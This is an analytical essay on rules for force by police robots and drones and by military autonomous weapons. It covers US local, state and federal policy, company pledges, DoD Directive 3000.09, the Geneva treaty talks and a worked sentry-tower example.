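Nobody has the figures needed to compare the accuracy of programs and officers. Getting them would require recordings of many real encounters in which researchers could establish what the person intended. Even if a program proved more accurate, police could use it to block force rather than start it. For example, it could lock a robot's launcher when it identified a suspected gun as a phone, and leave every decision to fire with a person. That would prevent many of the mistakes frightened officers make without letting a machine decide to hurt anyone. The program would sometimes block a justified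 shot, so the operator would need a way to override it.

### No force by robot

The strictest rule bars police from using a robot to apply any force to a person, whoever controls it. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended a New York City bill of this kind as a model for other places. The bill would have prohibited city police from using or threatening to use armed robots.

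The Policing Project's *Force* proposes a moratorium that would bar police from equipping a robot with a weapon for use against a person, using a robot in a way reasonably likely to injure someone, or using one to physically threaten someone. It argues that robotic force is too risky for now because oversight is weak and officers have legal protection, and that researchers know too little about its effects. The moratorium could last until a task force had studied the subject. The task force would also propose legal changes, such as removing immunity when reckless or negligent use of an armed robot injures someone. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project told Governing that arming robots might be appropriate in some situations, but that there isn't enough evidence yet.

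The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants a ban on armed police drones and robots, with no end date. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) asks for rules that forbid police from using drones or ground robots to harm people in any way, including by collision or with pepper spray, rubber bullets or Tasers. Cities would also have to stop buying weaponised machines.

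A total ban is easy to enforce because an inspector can see whether a robot has a launcher. If a rule allows force in some cases, somebody has to judge afterwards whether the operator had good reasons. The Policing Project doubts that American oversight is reliable enough for this, as did most of Axon's ethics board.

The ban seems hardest to justify when an armed man has shut himself alone in a room and says he will come out shooting. A robot could get a Taser within range of him, but under the ban officers would have to wait outside and might shoot him when he came out. Supporters can answer that nobody has shown that a robot with a Taser would work in that situation. But the ban would also stop police from finding out, which is one reason to prefer a moratorium accompanied by research.

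A ban on force also has to define force. The Policing Project would separately forbid a robot from intentionally touching people without consent or blocking their way, except in a rescue or to keep them from a hazard. Lubbock's operators would have broken that rule, but the Los Angeles County robot that took a barricaded suspect's gun in 2016 might not have, if it touched only the gun.

The New York Police Department's policy *Remote Controlled Robots* (February 2026) covers three ground robots, including the four-legged one that officers call Digidog. A trained operator at the scene must control each robot manually throughout its use. Officers may not use the robots to patrol, control crowds or immobilise suspects. According to the policy, the robots carry no weapons and are not for "offensive or enforcement actions".

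The NYPD's robot policy is a weaker commitment than a law because the department wrote it itself, under a city law that requires it to disclose its surveillance technology, and can describe additional uses in an addendum. The robots' video would also help little in reviewing a use of force, because the NYPD does not record it. Officers log only details such as the time, place, purpose and operator.

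Massachusetts legislators tried to put similar limits into law in the 2023–24 session, but their bill did not pass. It would have banned making, selling or using robots with mounted weapons, and barred police from using robots to threaten or physically restrain people, according to Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots*. The ACLU of Massachusetts, which supported the bill, says police would also have needed a warrant to send a robot onto private property, except in an emergency.

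### Less-lethal force with a human trigger

A looser rule lets a robot carry pepper spray or a Taser but requires a person to decide on each use. Axon's founder proposed this for his school drones. Oakland, California, ended up with a similar approach in 2022. Har and Lauer (2022), in *Police can now legally use killer robots*, report that the city's police dropped the idea of arming robots with shotguns after a public backlash but still planned to fit them with pepper spray.

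California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave the clearest official defence of this position when he vetoed a bill in September 2024. The bill would have made it an offence to build, sell or operate a robot with a weapon, with a fine of $100 to $2,000, according to CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024). It exempted defence contractors, academic research, robot competitions and film props that fire blanks, but not police. Audacy's *Gov. Newsom vetoes killer drone ban bill* reports that it passed both houses with no votes against, and that police groups objected at the last minute.

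Newsom (2024), in *AB 2681 Veto Message*, supported the bill's aim but wrote that it would also stop police from using remotely operated robots to apply less-lethal force to armed, barricaded suspects. He wrote that such force could protect officers and drive suspects "into the open". The first purpose reflects the familiar argument that a robot with spray can replace an officer with a gun. But when a robot drives a suspect out, what happens next depends on the officers waiting outside, who may shoot him if he comes out choking and still holding his gun.

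Newsom's veto also left California without a state ban on lethal police robots, although he objected only to police losing the use of less-lethal force. A bill that exempted less-lethal force under human control would have met his objection.

This threshold is hardest to defend when the target threatens nobody. If an operator decides to spray a protester sitting in a doorway, the rule is satisfied because a human made the decision, but the UN's guidance would forbid the spray. A rule for this threshold therefore has to state what threat justifies force as well as who decides, and it should probably require a greater threat than an officer at arm's length would need to use the same force.

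### Lethal force by remote control in emergencies

In November 2022, San Francisco's governing board voted eight to three to let police kill with robots in extreme situations. The board took up the question because a new state law required police to list their military-grade equipment and get public approval to use it. Board member Aaron Peskin first proposed forbidding robots to use force against anyone. According to Har and Lauer, the police replied that they would not put guns on robots but wanted the option of attaching explosives to break through barricades or disorient a suspect.

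The policy the board approved allowed only a few high-ranking officers to authorise deadly force by robot. Lives had to be at stake, and officers had to have tried other tactics or concluded that those would not work. Police chief Bill Scott argued that the city needed the option in case of a mass killing. EFF opposed the policy, repeating its warning that such equipment spreads to everyday policing. It cited military-grade Predator drones that had flown over protests.

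A week later, after protests, the board reversed itself and banned deadly force by robots. The city had about a dozen working ground robots, none of which had delivered an explosive device. The ban does not cover less-lethal force, so Guariglia thinks other cities should go further than San Francisco.

This threshold can meet the UN tests in an emergency. If a gunman is killing people in a building and police can't reach him, a bomb that a senior officer detonates by remote control may be as "strictly unavoidable" as a sniper's bullet. A total ban would force officers to either charge through his line of fire or let the killing continue.

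Police are more likely to use a slow robot against someone they have already cornered, as they did in Dallas. They must then show that he still threatens someone and that they can't wait. This is harder to show when the robot has let officers pull back to safety. A bomb delivered by robot can also kill hostages or neighbours. Mark Lomax, a former head of an association of tactical police officers, told Har and Lauer that this adds too much risk for many departments, particularly in populated cities.

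Explosives aimed at buildings are hard to classify as either lethal or non-lethal force. In June 2018, during a stand-off in Dixmont, Maine, police sent in a robot with a small charge to knock down one wall of a house, but the explosion brought down the roof. The man inside was shot twice afterwards and survived, and the state later settled his lawsuit. In April 2020, Maine police used a small charge to blow a door off a house in another stand-off. The suspect came out firing, and police shot him dead. A city that bans deadly force by robot would have to decide whether its ban covers a charge that police intend only for a wall.

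### Less-lethal force that a machine starts

No American police department, governor or legislature discussed here has argued for letting a robot decide by itself to spray or shock someone. Many organisations oppose it. Amnesty International (2014) called for a ban that includes less-lethal robotic weapons, both in and outside armed conflict, and Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) concludes that autonomous weapons would infringe basic human rights in law enforcement as well as war.

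Heyns's report to the United Nations describes automatic systems from a German company, VDI Technologiezentrum, that guard restricted areas by releasing tear gas when intruders ignore a warning and go further in.

Speed is the best argument for letting a machine start using force on its own. In a school attack, a program might spray a gunman five seconds before a human operator could, and a mistaken burst does fairly little harm. But attacks on any one school are extremely rare. Suppose a school is attacked once every 3,000 years on average, and its automatic sprayer fires by mistake once every ten years. The sprayer would hit harmless people 300 times for each attack. If each mistake does 5 units of harm and an attack does 100, as in the earlier firing-threshold example, the mistakes do 1,500 units of harm for each attack.

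The sprayer should get credit only for the extra harm it prevents by being faster than a human operator. If it prevents 20 units of extra harm, the sprayer does more good than harm only when it fires by mistake less than once every 750 years at each school. A manufacturer could test this without hurting anybody by running the software with the spray disconnected. To show a rate this low with 95 per cent confidence, the manufacturer would need about 2,250 school-years without a mistaken trigger, such as 1,125 schools for two years. Evidence could in principle support crossing this threshold, but it would have to be far better than anything a gun-detection company has published.

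A machine is easier to justify at a fence around a prison or power station, because few people climb it by accident and a loudspeaker can warn them. Even there, the machine would treat a deaf person or a confused patient the same way as an attacker, whereas guards could usually send someone to look. It would also be responding to trespass, while the UN guidance requires an imminent threat of injury.

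### State and federal law in 2025 and 2026

In *How 2026 Became a Turning Point for Drone Policy*, Klein and Williams (2026) count 23 US states that had enacted drone laws in 2026 by June. The laws mostly deal with disabling dangerous drones, closing airspace and banning foreign-made equipment. None of those they describe specifies when police may use a drone to hurt someone.

The main federal change is a law of 18 December 2025 that lets state and local officials act against threatening drones, as Bloomberg Law's *Counter-Drone Powers Expand After Trump Signs Defense Bill* (2025) reports. This power to stop drones is separate from any authority to use them against people.

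The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 488* (2026) comes closer to addressing who must approve a drone's use of force, but leaves the question open. It provides for a trial of school response drones in one to four schools, chosen in the order they apply. It requires the company that runs the drones to keep the schools' maps confidential and coordinate its training procedures with the state police and sheriffs. The state's education department would report on the results every year from the end of 2027. The bill doesn't mention pepper gel, collisions or any other kind of force. If the company's drones carry pepper gel, as the Florida ones do, the company and the officials who write its procedures will have to decide who must approve using the gel.

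*Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law* lists seven states that had barred police from using armed drones by 2017, including Virginia, Oregon and Wisconsin. Illinois followed in 2023. Guariglia (2026) is therefore too sweeping about several states when he writes, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, that many lawmakers and residents are realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. Florida also banned weaponised drones in 2017, yet its schools now have drones that carry pepper gel. Whether the ban allows these drones may depend on how the statute defines a weapon and on any later exemption.

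North Dakota is the clearest example of a state that leaves room for police drones with less-lethal weapons. Its 2015 law forbids police to arm a drone with "lethal" weapons. The sponsor's original bill would have banned all weapons, but legislators narrowed it after police lobbying. The narrower wording removes the most obvious legal objection to a drone armed with a Taser.

Most of these laws were written for aircraft, so a ground robot with the same pepper launcher may fall outside them. San Francisco faces the opposite risk. Its 2022 debate was about ground robots, but its police now fly drones regularly. In *EFF to San Francisco Police*, Lipton and Hussain (2026) write that drone use has outpaced the department's documented policy and that a new policy is under discussion.

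Some bills would close such gaps. Governing describes a New York state bill that would ban weaponised police robots as well as unarmed ones that "may potentially cause injury". Read literally, that wording could cover almost any heavy robot, since even Digidog weighs about 70 pounds and could injure someone by falling on them. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a separate New York proposal that would restrict only civilians, and a Montana one that would have restricted local police too.

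### Germany and Britain

When the German state of Bavaria rewrote its police law in 2018, it allowed police to use drones for surveillance under certain conditions but banned arming the drones. The ban makes no exception for less-lethal weapons.

British rules focus more on the weapon than on the robot. Police need the Home Secretary's approval for a new less-lethal weapon, which comes after officials review medical and technical evidence. A force would probably need fresh approval to fix a Taser to a drone, because the existing tests cover a Taser held by an officer. The system requires someone to decide how much autonomy to allow before the first use, though it sets no threshold in advance. In an American state with no relevant law, a police chief may be able to decide alone, as David Brown did in Dallas.

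### Company pledges

Where no law applies, the manufacturer's terms may be the only written limit. Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes Digidog, forbids customers to arm its robots and, according to the ACLU of Florida, says it will revoke the licence of any customer that does. In October 2022 the company and five other robot makers publicly pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. Boston Dynamics also supported the failed Massachusetts bill, which would have bound its competitors too.

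Such terms can take effect quickly and in every state at once. A police department that loses its licence may also lose software updates and repairs, which matter for such a complex machine. The terms can also become part of public rules. The ban on using New York's robots "as a weapon" appears in the part of the NYPD policy that sets out the manufacturers' recommended practices.

But a pledge binds only the company that makes it. Ghost Robotics, another American maker of robot dogs, has built one with a rifle for the military, so a buyer who wants an armed robot can go there instead. A manufacturer also can't enforce its pledge unless it finds out about a breach. In 2024, a robot dog that looked like a Unitree model carried a rifle in a Chinese army exercise. Unitree, which had signed the 2022 pledge, said it did not sell to the military.

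Companies can also change their minds, as Skydio did in 2026. Skydio supplies many American police departments with drones, including fleets that fly to emergency calls. Guariglia reports that in June its chief executive, Adam Bry, was asked on a podcast about the belief that Skydio would stop the military from arming its drones. Bry said, "This is an area where I’ve gotten some things wrong," and called it misguided for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses that seem bad to them.

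Guariglia takes this to mean Skydio will not restrict what its customers, including police, do with their drones. That goes a little beyond what Bry said, because he was asked about the military, and a company could sensibly treat soldiers and police differently. His answer still shows how easily a company can drop a pledge. Skydio's customers and the people its drones fly over learned of the new position from a podcast, whereas San Francisco's board needed two public votes to change its policy and change it back, and residents could protest in between.

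Bry's reasoning also supports legislation, because if engineers shouldn't decide which uses of a drone are acceptable, elected lawmakers have to decide for police. Guariglia reaches the same conclusion because he doesn't trust companies to restrain the police departments they sell to. A city that likes Boston Dynamics' terms could copy them into law, where they would apply to every manufacturer's robots and remain in force even if the company changed its policy.

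## How much autonomy military rules allow

Limits on military robots come from each country's policy and the treaties it chooses to join. The United States has published one of the most detailed national policies. Treaty talks in Geneva have not yet produced a binding rule.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the January 2023 version the first major update. That version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

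The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of human judgement depends on the circumstances. For example, a person might only need to decide when to switch on a ship's missile defences, but might need to judge each shot from a gun that could hit people in a town. The duty also applies to how the weapon is designed. Other provisions require the people who use the weapon to be trained and to take care, but none sets a minimum time for looking at a target.

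Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the 2023 text does not contain the phrase "in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the earlier version, and added that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The official may have been describing the military's current practice, which the military could change without changing the policy.

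The main safeguard is a review by senior officials. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The same group must approve it again before the military fields it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. They have to confirm, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people who aren't targets, and has passed a legal review.

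A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs this review too, so the American military could not approve a drone like the Altius as semi-autonomous and later let it attack without an operator's approval unless it went back to the senior officials. But the review covers only weapons that are intended to work autonomously, so a drone that could choose its own targets but has no official mode for doing so can avoid it. The CSIS proposal to include software would close part of this gap by taking into account what a program can do.

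The directive also limits what an operator can select in advance, since "a general class of targets" does not count as a specific target group. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request new instructions. Russia's V2U drone apparently searches for targets without a radio link. An American drone operating that way couldn't request instructions, so it would have to stop.

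Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is. CSIS calls it "incredibly rigorous", but the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which collects AI laws and bills, lists a provision for notifying Congress of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration.

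Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The directive's review does not rule out any kind of autonomous weapon. Three officials could approve a machine that finds and attacks people on its own, provided it passed the tests and the lawyers found it lawful.

### Less-lethal force and the exemptions

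Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Neither do three kinds of weapon that select their own targets:

- supervised weapons that protect a base or a crewed vehicle from equipment such as missiles, when an attack is very fast or involves many targets at once
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels from equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

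Kinetic force works by impact, as a bullet or a baton does. Non-kinetic force includes radio jamming, light and microwaves. A jammer that automatically cuts the link between a drone and its pilot would fall under the last exemption.

All three exemptions apply only when the target is equipment, which the directive calls "materiel", but the directive covers non-lethal as well as lethal force. A robot that chooses a person by itself and uses a pepper ball, a Taser or a dazzling laser on them therefore needs the same two rounds of senior approval as one with a machine gun.

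The strict rule still seems right even though a laser's momentary glare does far less harm than a bullet, because the hard part with either weapon is picking out the right person. Once the software is approved to choose people for the laser, replacing the laser with a gun is a small hardware change. The directive requires a new review when algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or enemy countermeasures change. It doesn't list a switch to a more harmful weapon, though a reviewer would probably treat the gun as a new mission.

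The line between people and equipment is less clear when someone is inside the equipment. A machine that automatically stalls approaching cars with a burst of microwaves applies non-kinetic force to an engine. Read literally, the rule exempts the machine if it counts as non-lethal, even though a driver who loses power at 100 km/h could die. A laser that dazzles the camera on an uncrewed boat would also be exempt, but using it on a helmsman would need senior approval. A net that entangles a propeller works by contact, so it probably falls outside the non-kinetic exemption, though it might still qualify as a supervised defence of a crewed ship.

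### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year afterwards. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December there was no public sign of the new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing it, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

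The memorandum gives only hints. It requires the military's AI to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. A weapon could meet that definition if a supervisor had a limited time to veto each shot, or arguably if an officer corrected the software after a bad strike. Neither arrangement requires anyone to approve a shot beforehand. But the definition covers all AI in national security, and the revised directive could be stricter about weapons.

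In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former officials Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum separately. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision and has studied automation bias with Kahn, finds more continuity than change. He thinks an update makes sense given how fast the technology has moved, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy built on accountability. He also told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is plausible where a faulty drone might attack its own side, because commanders have an obvious reason to reject it, but they have less reason when the people at risk are foreign civilians.

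Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, worries more about haste. He asked the defence secretary in a letter what would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months. Both concerns are reasonable, but a yearly review addresses only the concern about outdated policy.

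New rules also need staff to apply them. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The office does not grant the senior approvals, but the directive requires weapons with AI to follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible use.

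### Anthropic's contract limits

For a time, one of the stricter limits on American weapons came from a supplier, Anthropic, whose contract terms barred the military from using its Claude models in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance at home. In January 2026, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, and Anthropic sued.

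Anthropic's terms were stricter than the Pentagon's policy, because the directive allows a fully autonomous weapon that passes the senior review. "Any lawful use" therefore includes such weapons, unless some other law forbids them.

NSPM-11 strengthens the Pentagon's position. Agencies must make sure no company can disable or secretly alter a system that soldiers depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Exceptions can last up to a year. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, as saying there is "absolutely no question" that the dispute with Anthropic prompted the memorandum. Even so, Freedberg reports that the National Security Agency was using one of Anthropic's models.

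The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. If a swarm ran software from five companies with different rules, an officer might have to check five contracts before an attack, and a company could change its terms during a war. Voters also can't remove a company's executives. Anthropic's supporters can answer that "lawful" is a weak limit when Congress has passed no law on the subject and the government interprets existing laws itself. Nguyen thinks the dispute didn't settle who has the authority to set the limits, and wants Congress to write the main rules into law.

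If suppliers can no longer refuse particular uses, whether a person must approve force depends more on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. The dispute did not itself authorize any machine to fire.

### The Senate's proposal and a new command

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons as part of its annual defence bill. As Liang describes them, the rules would write the existing senior review into law and require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording is stricter than the directive's, which mainly requires weapons to be designed to allow such judgement. An operator who could have checked a target but didn't would be harder to defend under the bill. NOTUS notes that neither the bill nor the directive explains what the judgement would involve.

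The bill is more specific about machines. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to choose targets. These rules would not require a human in the loop, because a weapon with a veto window could satisfy them. But a drone that nobody can contact after launch would probably not satisfy them, unless a court or the Pentagon decided that an automatic shutdown was enough. The records would also help investigators after a strike like the one in Minab.

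The committee went further on nuclear weapons and would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill to forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee did not include that ban.

Liang considered the bill's path through Congress uncertain. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, telling it to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive. The Senate rules would also rely on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department had asked to cut by two thirds. A cut that large would make it hard for the office to test more weapons more thoroughly.

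The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has not so far changed who may authorise force. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of October 2027 for a first working version. The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of uncrewed systems. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers without it.

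Under the committee's proposal, a new robotics command would use its forces "through other combatant commands", which suggests that commanders in those commands would still order the attacks. The new command would also have to follow Directive 3000.09, which applies to every combatant command. It could still influence individual decisions through training and doctrine. If it taught every unit to let drones attack unless an operator vetoed the attack in time, instead of requiring prior approval, that would affect more attacks than a single commander's choice.

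### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a protocol.

Jurist summarises the main positions. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the drafters of those laws did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Seven governments, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to doing so. The Red Cross also wants binding rules, to preserve meaningful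 human control over the use of force.

Each member state can block a decision, so the text grew weaker as the meeting went on. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night from a viewpoint sympathetic to a treaty. The majority began the week planning to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and the member states will decide later whether it should be binding.

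Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the reaction suggested, since Russia could have refused to agree to a protocol under either word. The removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more important, because the experts could now produce a document that contains neither. The consensus requirement also lets any member block the draft, and then its adoption as a protocol.

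States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind the states that joined and might make the weapons less acceptable, but it would probably leave out some of the armies most likely to use them. Members can also leave, as several European countries near Russia decided to do with the mine treaty in 2025.

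### What "lethal" means in the talks

The experts' official subject is "lethal autonomous weapons systems". If "lethal" limits what the future instrument covers, an army could argue that the instrument doesn't cover a robot with a Taser or a dazzling laser. The American directive explicitly covers non-lethal force, so in this respect one country's own policy could be broader than the international rules.

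The word "lethal" in "lethal autonomous weapon systems" may turn out to have no legal force. The experts' 2025 working draft described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. That description does not require the target to die. The Red Cross avoids the problem by using the term "autonomous weapon systems". But the experts adopted a much weaker report in September 2026, and the November decision leaves the content open, so a state could still try to give the word legal force.

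A weapon need not kill to be banned under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 1995 protocol forbids laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Lasers that only dazzle remain legal, but armies must take precautions to avoid blinding people with them.

The convention applies to armed conflicts and excludes riots and similar disturbances, so removing the word "lethal" would not extend it to policing. A country could accept a protocol that strictly limits a robot in war and still let its police use the same robot on protesters.

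### Where to draw the line for an armed sentry

Suppose an army outpost has a tower with a camera, a dazzling laser and a machine gun. The tower shines the laser at anyone who comes within 200 metres of the fence and shoots anyone who then crosses a second line at 100 metres. It can also shoot down small drones. A guard in a bunker watches the screen.

A military rule could specify what harm the tower may do, what it may aim at, what the guard must do, or when and where the tower may operate. The table shows what the tower could do without the guard's approval under each rule.

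| Rule | Dazzle a person | Shoot a person | Shoot down a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of harm: nothing likely to kill or maim | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kind of target: equipment only | No | No | Yes |
| Human role: the guard approves every use | No | No | No |
| Time and area: inside the 200-metre strip, for two hours after a confirmed attack | Yes, within the limits | Yes, within the limits | Yes, within the limits |

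**Degree of harm.** This rule lets the tower use the laser at once and lets the guard concentrate on the gun. But the harm from a laser depends on distance. If the beam widens in proportion to distance, it is about 100 times as intense at 20 metres as at 200. Someone who climbs out of a ditch near the tower could suffer lasting eye damage from a beam that would only dazzle them further away. The designer would have to make the laser measure the distance before firing and reduce its power at close range.

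The laser also affects the later decision to shoot. Like the dazzled helmsman, a man who can't see may keep coming, and the guard may think he ignored the warning. A rule based on harm would need to cover the whole sequence, including what the guard concludes from the man's response to the laser.

**Kind of target.** The Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, and Stop Killer Robots wants a similar ban. Under such a ban, the tower could still shoot down drones by itself, the task where its speed helps most. Its sensors can also distinguish a drone from a person much more reliably than an attacker from a lost shepherd, and its software wouldn't need to recognize surrender.

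Vehicles make this rule harder to apply. Israel's Harpy drone, which has searched for and destroyed enemy radars since the early 1990s, was arguably an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security. A radar is equipment, but it usually has a crew nearby. If a van drives towards the fence, the software may classify the van as a vehicle while the laser shines into the driver's eyes. The rule would work better if it excluded any target that might have people in or beside it, but then the tower couldn't stop a truck bomb without the guard.

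Here the guard must approve both the laser and the gun. A man walking at 1.4 metres a second takes about 143 seconds to cover the 200 metres to the fence. If several people appear at once and the guard needs 30 seconds to assess each, she can assess four before the rest reach the fence. If they run at five metres a second, they arrive in 40 seconds and she can assess only one. An army that expects large attacks will therefore want more guards or a veto window, which is cheaper.

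The rule must also state how many approvals it requires. If one approval at 200 metres covers the whole sequence, the tower could dazzle a man and then shoot him about 71 seconds later, after he has crossed the second line, even if he has thrown away his rifle by then. The tower would arguably not need the senior review, because a person chose the target. Requiring a second approval, based on a new look at the man, would prevent this.

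**Time and area.** Fences and warning signs keep most harmless people out of the strip, and limiting how long the tower works by itself reduces the risk to the rest. Suppose 12 harmless people a year wander past both lines at random times. A tower that always works by itself would shoot all 12. If it works by itself only for the two hours after each attack, and the outpost is attacked once a month, that adds up to 24 hours a year. On average, one harmless person would cross the lines during those hours every 30 years.

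But people don't move at random during an attack. Villagers run from the shooting, and soldiers on patrol hurry back to the outpost. If harmless people are 50 times as likely to enter the strip during those two hours, the tower would shoot about 1.6 of them a year. The directive already requires limits on time and area that match the commander's intentions, but it sets no maximum, so a commander could choose a whole valley for a week.

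The safest arrangement that still uses this tower's speed is probably to let it act alone only against drones, within limits of time and area, and to require separate approvals for the laser and the gun. This would put the soldiers in the outpost at greater risk if 20 attackers ran at the fence together. The guard could select all 20 as a group so that the gun could fire without waiting for 20 decisions. But if one of them stopped and raised his hands, the guard would have to notice and remove him from the group within seconds.
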